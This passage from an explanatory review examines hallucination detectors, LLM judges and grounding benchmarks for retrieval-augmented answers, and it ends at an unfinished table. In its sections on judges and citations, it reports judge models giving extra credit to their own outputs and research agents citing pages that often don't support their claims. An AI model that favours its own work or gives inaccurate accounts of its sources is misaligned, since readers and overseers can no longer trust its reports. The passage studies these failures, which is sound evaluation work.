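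MiniCheck is a small verifier trained to fix that weakness. For its training data, GPT-3.5 split each claim into facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the refund period, the pair might be "Exchanges are possible for 15 days" and "The refund period is three times as long as the exchange period". GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the pairs. Removing one sentence usually gives a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim, and MiniCheck has to learn to tell the two documents apart. This method and another that deletes sentences from real documents produced 14,000 training examples. The largest MiniCheck model was also trained on 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset.

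The table gives balanced accuracy on the original ten datasets and the cost of checking all 13,000 or so claims at 2024 prices.

| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed (11 billion parameters) | Entailment model | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| AlignScore (355 million) | Entailment and related tasks | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (770 million) | Small verifier | 74.7% | $0.24 |
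| GPT-3.5 | Language-model judge | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Language-model judge | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | Language-model judge | 75.3% | $107 |

Span detectors mark the unsupported words without splitting the answer first. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) takes the source, the question and the answer together, estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported, and joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a span. In the refund answer, it should highlight "30". The larger version has 396 million parameters, and the system checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. On RAGTruth's test set, it reached an F1 of 79.2% for deciding whether an answer contained unsupported text and 58.9% for marking the right characters. A prompted GPT-4 Turbo reached 63.4% on the first task, because it caught 98% of the flawed answers but more than half of its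 flags were wrong. LettuceDetect had the advantage of being trained on RAGTruth's own training set. It later gained support for seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic. LettuceDetect doesn't show the reader which part of the source conflicts with the highlighted words.

A language model can judge claims with just a prompt and no special training. The prompt in *ThinknCheck* (2026) asks for a short chain of reasoning and then a one-word verdict, "only using the facts in the document". The restriction matters because the judge may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the source. In Bouke's tests, a judge with 14 billion parameters was only slightly better than MiniCheck at ranking unsupported sentences on RAGTruth when both read the full source (AUC 0.853 against 0.831), and it needed about 28 times as much computing per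 sentence. On meeting summaries, the judge's lead was much larger (0.881 against 0.788).

In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. Five of them held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in mid-November, with averages between 78.5% and 79.5%. The leader, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, averaged 78.4% on the ten original datasets, about three points above GPT-4's score in 2024. This is slow progress compared with how much language models improved at other tasks over the same period.

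Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, combine two decision models with a general language model. Their system counts evidence against a claim only if two of the three models agree. It scored 79.5% on the full test, level with nimble-v4-max. Their results on a sample of 2,992 claims are more informative, because they show what a single average can hide:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
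|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Decision model A and the general model are within a point of each other on balanced accuracy, but model A misses about a third of the unsupported claims, while the general model misses about a fifth. A hospital would probably prefer the general model, even though it raises more false alarms. The combined system's lead over the general model alone is not statistically significant.

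The most accurate judges are given labelled examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, FaithJudge. Before judging a summary, the model is given other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people marked in them and their reasons for concern. On FaithBench, a deliberately difficult dataset, this raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini from at most 68.8% to 84.0%. The method is useful for ranking new models on a fixed set of articles, but it can't check the refund answer unless someone has already labelled several other answers about the same handbook page.

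### When splitting is worth the cost

Splitting claims into smaller facts requires more checks, and strong checkers don't seem to need it for a simple verdict. When Tang, Laban and Durrett split the claims in LLM-AggreFact, which are mostly single sentences, into two to four facts each, GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points and the cost doubled. The largest MiniCheck model's accuracy fell by 1.4 points. In a comparison by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 77.4% when judging whole summaries and 73.0% when judging their claims separately, although the prompts also differed. A MiniCheck model with 355 million parameters did better on separate claims, scoring 68.8% against 62.5% on whole summaries.

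*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into sub-claims improved verdicts when each sub-claim came with its own evidence and the sub-claims' verdicts were reliable. When the evidence wasn't specific to each sub-claim, or the sub-claims' verdicts were unreliable, splitting could make no difference or make the verdicts worse.

Splitting an answer into claims has a clearer advantage when someone wants to know which claim is wrong, for example to remove it. On RAGTruth++, a relabelled part of RAGTruth, RT4CHART had an F1 of 77.6% for whole answers, and the best rival detector reached 42.4%. A single prompt asking GPT-4o mini, the model RT4CHART uses, to mark the unsupported text is a better comparison. It scored 72.7%, so splitting and windowing added about five points. But for marking the right characters, RT4CHART scored 40.4%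 and the single prompt 8.1%. The full procedure cost about one cent per answer.

### Checking names and numbers, or removing the evidence

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check smaller units than claims. Their method extracts each name, number and noun phrase from the answer and finds the stretch of source that fits it best. It scores the match in spelling, in meaning and in numerical value. The numerical score for an item s and its evidence e is

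C(s, e) = |N(s) ∩ N(e)| / |N(s) ∪ N(e)|

where N is the set of numbers in a text. If the handbook sentence gives 45 days for refunds and 30 for exchanges, the "30 days" in the wrong refund answer shares one of two distinct numbers and scores ½. The claim that a customer can return a coat bought 40 days ago follows from the handbook, but its number scores 0.

To filter out accidental matches, the method repeats the comparison after small changes, such as stripping the punctuation or removing the strongest piece of evidence. A match counts as stable if it remains after these changes. A fact that the source states only once can fail this test, because removing that one sentence removes all its support.

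In their main tests, Jia and colleagues use these scores only to produce training examples, which teach a language model to repeat an answer with tags around the unsupported items. Averaged over three datasets, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.88 depending on the model, 0.02 to 0.03 above the best competing method. The models were Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, which are two to three years old. The method is well suited to catching a wrong name or date, but it is less clear how it would catch an answer with the right items in the wrong relation, such as one that swapped the refund and exchange periods.

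Bouke's method can also remove one passage at a time and return the one whose removal lowers a sentence's probability most. Three annotators judged these passages for 120 supported sentences and found that 58% fully supported the sentence and another 24.5% partly did. Adding the method's signal to other checkers helped only the weaker ones. It raised MiniCheck's AUC from 0.792 to 0.832 when MiniCheck read the source in pieces, but letting MiniCheck read the whole source worked equally well without the signal.

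### Fetching the evidence by search

The checks so far test faithfulness. Testing factual correctness takes the same steps, except that the evidence comes from a search of the outside world. FActScore established this method in 2023. It splits a biography written by a model into short facts, checks each against retrieved text, and reports the share that the text supports. That share counts every fact equally, so one serious error among thirty trivial truths hardly affects it. Tang, Laban and Durrett count 26 to 41 facts in a biography of 110 to 150 words, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. SAFE extended the approach with search in 2024.

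GauntletScore, a current example, normally searches the web and public records, ranks sources by quality, and counts sources with a common origin only once, as Bayes' rule requires. Hobbs and Hinson turned the search off for their LLM-AggreFact run because that benchmark supplies the text for each claim. Their score of 79.5% is therefore for checking claims against a given document, and the search-based version remains untested on this benchmark.

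For the refund answer, the two tests agree only on the 30-day claim, which fails both. The desk claim passes the handbook test but is false, because the handbook is out of date. The handbook is also incomplete, so the delivery claim fails that test even though it is true. A checker that correctly compares claims with the handbook can therefore still approve a false claim and reject a true one.

A web search may not reveal the shop's actual practice either. Many pages online list 30-day return policies, so a careless search-based checker could find plenty that seem to confirm "30 days", and these would be the same kind of page that gave the model its wrong prior. A search for the location of a desk in one shop may find nothing, but that wouldn't make a claim about the location false.

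### How far to trust the human labels

All the scores above measure agreement with human labels, and some of those labels are wrong. *RAGTruth* (2024) contains nearly 18,000 labelled answers and summaries. According to *LUMINA* (2025), they come from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and 2,700 of them form the test set. When annotators rechecked 408 of the test items for RAGTruth++, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

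Yu, Zhang and colleagues extended the relabelling to almost the entire test set. A language model compared each answer with its labels and disagreed in 1,546 cases, which two of the researchers then reviewed. They found unsupported text in 676 answers that the original annotators had passed as clean, and added 3,540 spans in all:

| Kind of error | Share of added spans |
|---|---|
| Generalization beyond the source | 38.6% |
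| Wrong number or faulty logic | 25.4% |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 8.1% |
| Other | 10.3% |

The prior-knowledge errors look like memory override in ordinary text. One source called a plaintiff "Joe Doe", and the model changed this to "John Doe", the usual placeholder name. Nobody examined the model's internals to confirm the cause. Human annotators can easily miss errors like this.

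On the new labels, LettuceDetect's precision rose from 80% to 91%, because some of its supposed false alarms had been correct. Its recall fell from 78% to 54.5%; it had learned from training labels with the same gaps as the old ones. RT4CHART scored highest, with an F1 of 84.5%, but that result needs some caution because its developers also made the new labels, and a language model chose which cases they reviewed.

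The F1 is also less impressive than it looks. The relabelled set has 1.68 times as many flawed answers as before. If the 676 new ones account for the whole increase, about 62% of all answers are flawed, and flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 77%. RT4CHART came close to flagging every answer when it used a different language model, GLM-4.7. It caught 99.2% of the flawed answers, but only 66.3% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 79.5%.

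FaithBench shows that careful annotators can still disagree about whether a summary is consistent with its source. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which existing checkers disagreed, and had 11 annotators, most of them specialists, label them. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", the annotators could use "benign" for additions that a reader would accept and "questionable" for disputed cases. The choice of label can depend heavily on what the annotator knows. Someone who knew the shop would probably call the refunded delivery charge benign, while someone who had only the handbook would have no reason to.

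Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.748 for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.679 when they counted benign cases as consistent, and to 0.58 when they added "questionable" as a third class. All three figures are from after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

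Disagreement like this limits every checker's score. If 10% of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect checker would have a balanced accuracy of 90%, and one that scored higher would have learned the annotators' mistakes. In the original tests on FaithBench, the best checker reached only 57.7%. Tamber and colleagues later dropped the benign and questionable summaries and changed how they combined the annotators' labels. GPT-4o's score with a similar prompt rose from 56.3% to 62.5%, though the dataset had also grown.

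FaithJudge's 84.0% likewise covers only the clear cases, which leaves out 151 of the 750 summaries. When it did judge the 84 benign summaries, it flagged 34 and passed 50. When "benign" was a separate label, it gave that label to only 10 of the 84. A team that wants to allow harmless additions can't yet rely on the judge to identify them.

Faulty labels may also explain why scores have barely improved on ExpertQA, a dataset in LLM-AggreFact made up of answers to questions written by experts. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on it in 2024, and the six best systems on the leaderboard in November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%, although the leaders had gained six or seven points on some of the other datasets. Either the claims in ExpertQA are unusually hard to check, or many of the labels don't follow from the documents supplied with the claims. Relabelling ExpertQA, as others have done for RAGTruth,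 would show which.

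## Checkers misled by their own beliefs

A language-model judge also has a memory from training. If its training data also included many 30-day return policies, the judge has much the same prior about refunds as the assistant it is checking. It may then reject the correct answer, "45 days", even though the handbook supports it (a false rejection), or accept "30 days" even though the handbook contradicts it (a false acceptance).

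False acceptance hides memory override, because the same prior belief that produced the wrong answer also leads the checker to accept it. False rejection is harmful too, since a system that deletes every rejected claim would delete the correct refund period.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) named the underlying tendency attestation bias, in which a model decides whether a text entails a claim by whether it remembers the claim as true. Ordinary tests can miss this bias because a biased model still does well when the supported claims are true and the unsupported ones are false. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reports a pipeline that substantially reduces the bias on a difficult entailment dataset.

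### Swapping the reference answer

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen language models as judges (three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen). Each judge sees a question, a short reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. The questions came from NQ-Open (real search queries), PopQA, SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA (questions about facts that change at different speeds).

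The researchers then replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon could become Joyce John II. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. GPT-4o wrote one sentence giving the original answer and one giving the swapped answer, which made four pairings for each question. One SciQ item asks what Iceland is made up of:

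| Reference | Candidate | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | "Iceland is composed of a series of volcanoes." | Accept |
| Volcanoes | "Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers." | Reject |
| Glaciers | "Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers." | Accept |
| Glaciers | "Iceland is composed of a series of volcanoes." | Reject |

Lee and colleagues score each kind of reference by balanced accuracy, on which a coin toss gets 50%, and report the gap between the two:

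gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy at matching one short answer to another fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance. With plausible swaps, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%.

To test whether memory caused the gap, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used the judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference. The gap nearly vanished, so the judges could do the task when the reference agreed with them. This test doesn't fully isolate the effect of memory, because a judge's own wrong answers are usually plausible, and plausible swaps already produced small gaps in many judges (3.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B on NQ-Open). GPT-4o had a gap of 13 points with plausible swaps on NQ-Open, so memory could explain more of its drop.

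Judges had larger gaps when the false reference named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it named an obscure one. Gaps were smallest for fast-changing facts. Augenstein reported the opposite for models answering questions, where documents had less influence on changeable facts than on static ones. The tasks and datasets differ, and neither result explains the other.

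### Size, reasoning and prompts

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that greater capability doesn't solve the problem is right only about model size. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters had gaps of 23.7, 30.4 and 24.2 points. Two models trained to reason before they answer lost less. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 7.2 points on NQ-Open, where the plain version lost 28.9.

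The paper's appendix separates the two kinds of error. These are the figures for SciQ with random swaps:

| Judge | Gap (points) | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 44.3 | 81.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 40.0 | 7.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 85.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 13.8 | 5.6% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.2% | 8.2% |

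GPT-4o rejected most candidates of both kinds, as though an answer had to match the reference and also be true. The reasoning versions of Qwen made far fewer false rejections but more false acceptances, the error that would let "30 days" through. The small reasoning version accepted the remembered answer three times out of four. Reasoning looked better on plausible swaps, which are closer to a handbook that says 45 days. On those, Qwen-3-30B's false acceptances fell from 36.6% to 5.8% with reasoning.

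Lee and colleagues tried different prompts only on GPT-4o. Telling it to rely solely on the reference cut the SciQ gap with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step raised the gap to 66.2. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is, and the swapped reference was "Bing Russell". In its reasoning, GPT-4o called the reference incorrect, named Shere Khan, and rejected the candidate that matched the reference. With plausible swaps, though, step-by-step reasoning cut the gap from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA and from 8.4 to 2.1 on FreshQA. Lee and colleagues conclude that prompting gives limited relief, which is too pessimistic for plausible swaps.

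### From short answers to passages

Sun, Bai and Dredze noticed the same problem while grading free-text answers that were supposed to come only from a passage. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 examples, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and humans and 0.90 between humans. If right and wrong answers were equally common, that difference would amount to about three of the 50 examples, so it is weak evidence on its own.

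Their example is a question about whether a toothache can be treated at home. The passage said that it could, and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes". A model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was wrong and dangerous, although the answer was correct under the task's rules. The example may not show the effect of GPT-4o's own beliefs, since a judge might also reject motor oil for safety reasons.

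Sun, Bai and Dredze suggest that stronger models may be worse judges, partly because plausible passages strongly swayed GPT-5.2 away from what it remembered, even when it was told to ignore them. But their judge made the opposite mistake of relying too little on the text. They didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 suggest the opposite of their claim about stronger models.

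A biased judge can also distort research on memory override. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn lists of Czech and Slovak facts, some true and some altered, into sentences. Two judge models then scored the same sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Kimi K3 scored sentences about altered facts 0.05 points lower than those about true facts, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.18 lower. A team using only DeepSeek would have reported a memory effect more than three times as large as a team using only Kimi.

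DeepSeek's overall agreement with people gave little sign of a problem, since 81% of its scores were within one point of theirs. Even Kimi scored true facts 0.35 points higher than people did but altered ones only 0.16 points higher, a difference larger than the effect it was supposed to measure. The judges' beliefs may not be the cause. When the researchers asked the judges which sentences were false, neither could tell reliably, and neither gave lower scores than people did to the sentences it labelled false.

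### Checking facts against evidence

The findings are less reassuring for judges that decide whether a claim is true. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, first asked seven models for repeated verdicts without evidence, and called a belief confident if every verdict was the same. When a confident belief was wrong, correct evidence changed it only 25% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. In all seven models, wrong beliefs changed more often when the model was unsure (in DeepSeek-V3, 67% of the time, against 41% for confident beliefs). Some of these failures may have occurred because the evidence was hard to apply to the claim.

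The researchers also altered the evidence so that it contradicted correct beliefs. The models kept their confident, correct verdicts between 30% and 72% of the time. Keeping the verdict is a success for a fact-checker but would be an error for a judge asked only what the handbook supports, so one score can't rank models for both jobs.

Memory can also affect which evidence a checker finds. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) studied a fact-checking system built on Llama 3.1 8B. Without any evidence, the model answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of 500 claims and gave another verdict from memory for the rest. The system normally has the model write an imaginary fact-checking article, then searches for real text that resembles it. The researchers instead asked the model for articles that supported each claim, refuted it or gave both sides.

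Each pair of searches had 42% to 56% of their combined results in common, yet no verdict's share of the total changed by more than 4 percentage points. The authors take this as a sign of robustness. It could equally mean that the evidence made little difference, and individual verdicts can change in opposite directions and cancel out in the totals. The model refused at least one request for a supporting article on 94 of the claims, but refused a request for a refuting article on only 2. Its refusals could therefore bias the search against a claim before the checker reads anything.

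### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

Using a different model as judge helps only if it makes different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct. These judges had no source to consult, so a judge given the source document should catch some mistakes that they would miss.

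Self-preference is a separate problem, in which a judge gives its own output extra credit. Measuring it requires an outside standard, because a good model may rate its own work highly for good reason. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 responses from nine models and fitted, in simplified form,

judge's score = baseline + β × human score + γ (if the response is its own) + λ (if it comes from the same family)

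Here γ is the extra credit a judge model gives its own responses, and λ is the extra credit it gives those of related models. Across six qualities, including helpfulness and faithfulness, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both themselves and their relatives. The pattern was different for faithfulness alone, where Mistral Large favoured itself more than on other qualities and Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models, though reasoning models still had some.

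### Choosing a checker

A small trained verifier such as MiniCheck probably remembers fewer facts than a large judge, so it should rely less on its memory, but none of these experiments tested one with altered facts. Small models can also take other shortcuts. *HypoNLI* (2020) describes older entailment models that could often guess the verdict from the claim alone. One scored above 95% on examples where such guesses worked and below 60% where they didn't. MiniCheck's training on pairs of nearly identical documents should discourage guessing from the claim alone.

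Different kinds of checkers can also make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one trained decision model when both graded work against a rubric.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several families when there are no human ratings. That should dilute self-preference, but it does much less about shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families 1,000 entailment questions, each with 100 human labels. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

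k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Shared memory may not be the reason. About half of those unanimous errors came from seeing contradictions too readily, and many of the questions also divided the human annotators.

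Altered-fact tests have the best evidence, though as a way to choose a judge, not to repair one. The two versions of Qwen-3-30B scored almost the same with the original SciQ references, at 98.6% and 99.0%, but with random swaps they scored 49.3% and 85.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on such cases, but they didn't try it.

For the refund assistant, a tester could reuse the altered handbook page, which gives 60 days, and have the judge check both "60 days" and "30 days". The tester should count false rejections and false acceptances separately. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) also scores the reason a judge gives, because a judge can easily flag the right claim for the wrong reason. The test should include a claim about the delivery charge, which the handbook doesn't mention, because a judge that avoids the verdict "insufficient" may decide from memory. *Cherry-pick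 Override* (2026) found that four judges underused the verdicts "insufficient" and "conflicting" even when the instructions offered them.

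## Benchmarks and audits of models in use

People often paste a report into a language model and ask for a summary, or have an assistant search the web and answer with links. The answers still go beyond their sources, even though most users plant no false sentences in the prompt. Published rates of unsupported content range from about 3% of one model's summaries to more than 80% of another's cited claims, and a good part of that range comes from differences between the tests.

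### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. In one example, the model reads about court rulings on medical marijuana and has to explain what the First Circuit concluded. The people who wrote the requests avoided tasks that needed creativity, expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning.

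In version 2 of the benchmark, described by Cheng and colleagues, two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check whether the prompt supports every claim in a response that needs support. A response fails if even one of these claims is unsupported. The benchmark score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

A model could pass this check by saying almost nothing. If asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might answer that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which the company's annual report is unlikely to contradict. The judges therefore also decide whether a response properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, they mark it ineligible, and it counts as inaccurate even if the document fully supports it.

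The table gives some scores from December 2025, in per cent. The memory column comes from a companion test, FACTS Parametric, in which models answer trivia questions without being given a document.

| Model | Grounding | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
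| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

It would be natural to conclude that a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses go beyond the document, but the judges make too many mistakes for that. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 responses. Their precision and recall figures imply these counts:

| Judge | Passed, of 252 that people accepted | Failed, of 68 that people rejected |
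|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 46 |

At these rates, a model would score about 78 if the human raters accepted all its responses and about 42 if they rejected them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore close to the maximum. But o3 scored 36.2, which is below the minimum, so either the judges fail some models' responses more often than this sample suggests, or they disqualified many of o3's responses as ineligible. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations. They are more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often a model adds unsupported claims, and even the ranking depends on two judges from companies whose own models are ranked.

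The choice of judges can affect a score more than a new model does. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists older scores of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Version 2 uses the same prompts, but the two models score about 14 and 15 points lower. With the original judging prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the original three judges, passed 58 of the 68 responses that people had rejected.

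### Does a better memory make a model less faithful?

The FACTS scores give little evidence that models with better memory stick less closely to their documents, although larger models answered from memory more often in the planted-conflict experiments. Across all 15 models, the correlation between grounding and memory scores is 0.33, which is positive but too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a poor memory score and the second-best grounding score, while o3 has a good memory score and a poor grounding score.

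Memory and grounding scores don't consistently move together from one version of a model to the next. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the memory score rose by 13 points and the grounding score fell by 5, both more than the margins of error. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, both scores fell. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the announcement of the results, reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory questions and 55% fewer on search questions, but doesn't mention that the failure rate on grounding rose by a fifth, from 25.8% to 31.0%.

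The memory test is also a rough measure of what a model knows. It uses 2,104 questions that five open models had all failed, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The questions are unrelated to the documents in the grounding test, so a high score doesn't show that the model had a competing belief about anything in those documents. A low score can also result from caution. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the questions and got half of the rest right.

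The December figures are a baseline for models that are now about a year old. In March 2026, a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the memory leaderboard with 78.9% and the search leaderboard with 85.6%, both slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's scores. Neither score measures grounding, where Gemini 3 Pro had slipped.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara ranks language models using HHEM, a hallucination detector that it sells. It prompts each model to summarise a set of articles without inferring anything or using its own knowledge, and to keep each summary to at most a fifth of the article's length. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. This rate excludes refusals, so Vectara reports them separately and leaves models that refuse more than 5% of the articles out of its main chart.

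By 2025 the models at the top of the list had similar scores. Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with 7,731 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are simple texts, such as a news story on panic attacks, and the rest are harder, such as a manual explaining which pins on a chip set its boot mode. Hallucination rates for the leading models rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Models hallucinated more on the harder articles and, generally, on the longer ones.

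The rise came from the articles, so comparing a model's rates on the old and new lists can't show whether it has improved. The rise also suits Vectara, which sells a remedy for hallucinations. Its announcement ends by recommending its detector and a companion product that corrects them. That is no reason to dismiss the ranking, but outsiders can't rerun it because Vectara keeps the articles private to stop developers from tuning their models to them. Tamber and colleagues, some of whom worked at Vectara, had already built another leaderboard in May 2025 using FaithJudge, the judge that is given labelled examples.

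### Do reasoning models add more?

Vectara observed that many models that reason before answering had high hallucination rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. If reasoning itself causes unsupported claims, switching it off should make summaries more faithful.

The evidence for this is thin because these models differ from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in size, training and style as well as in reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a closer comparison because they share a base model. Vectara reported that R1, the reasoning model, hallucinates more than V3. But R1 was also trained differently, which could have changed how it writes summaries.

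On FACTS Grounding, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and GPT-5 third, while o3 and o4-mini came last. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 45.6%, well below GPT-5 but well above o3.

Length could account for part of Vectara's pattern, since a summary with more claims has more chances to contain a bad one. If every claim carried the same independent risk, Gemini 3 Pro would have to make 4.4 times as many claims per summary as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for length to explain the whole gap, which seems like too many. Reasoning models may also draw more conclusions from what they read, which the prompt forbids even when the conclusion is sound. Running one model with reasoning on and off, and counting unsupported claims instead of flawed summaries, would test these explanations. Until someone does that, about all the leaderboards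 show is that some reasoning models add more to what they summarize.

### Citations in research reports

A deep research agent searches the web many times and writes a report with links that readers can follow to check its claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested what readers would find at those links.

One study gave agents built on 14 models research questions from a pool of 130. A program matched each sentence in the agents' reports with its link and checked whether the link opened. A language-model judge checked whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and then whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A sentence failed the last check if the page contradicted it or didn't contain the facts, or if the result was inconclusive.

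| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links in these reports nearly always lead to a real page on the right subject, but on these figures, the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it about half the time. Newer models weren't reliably better, as the two Claude Opus versions show. The three open models in the study did worse mainly because they often failed to produce a report with citations.

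Several features of the test probably make the scores in the last column too low. The judge of relevance received only 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. The paper doesn't give a limit for the judge of support. If the same limit applied, a claim supported only by the twentieth paragraph of a long article would fail, although the opening would still show that the article was on the right topic. This would produce the high relevance and low support found in the test. It wouldn't easily explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-5 Mini, unless the two cite pages of very different lengths.

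The rule for matching sentences to links is also harsh. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every earlier sentence that has no link of its own. In text by both people and models, such a link often applies only to the last sentence. Onweller and colleagues checked 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand while calibrating it, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

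The sample may also be smaller than 130 questions. The table gives the share of questions on which each model produced a cited report, and every share is a multiple of one-thirtieth. Some of these values, such as 16.7%, 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions, so the table is probably based on 30 questions per model.

### More searches, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls an agent could make. Support for the cited claims fell in both of the models they tested:

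| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
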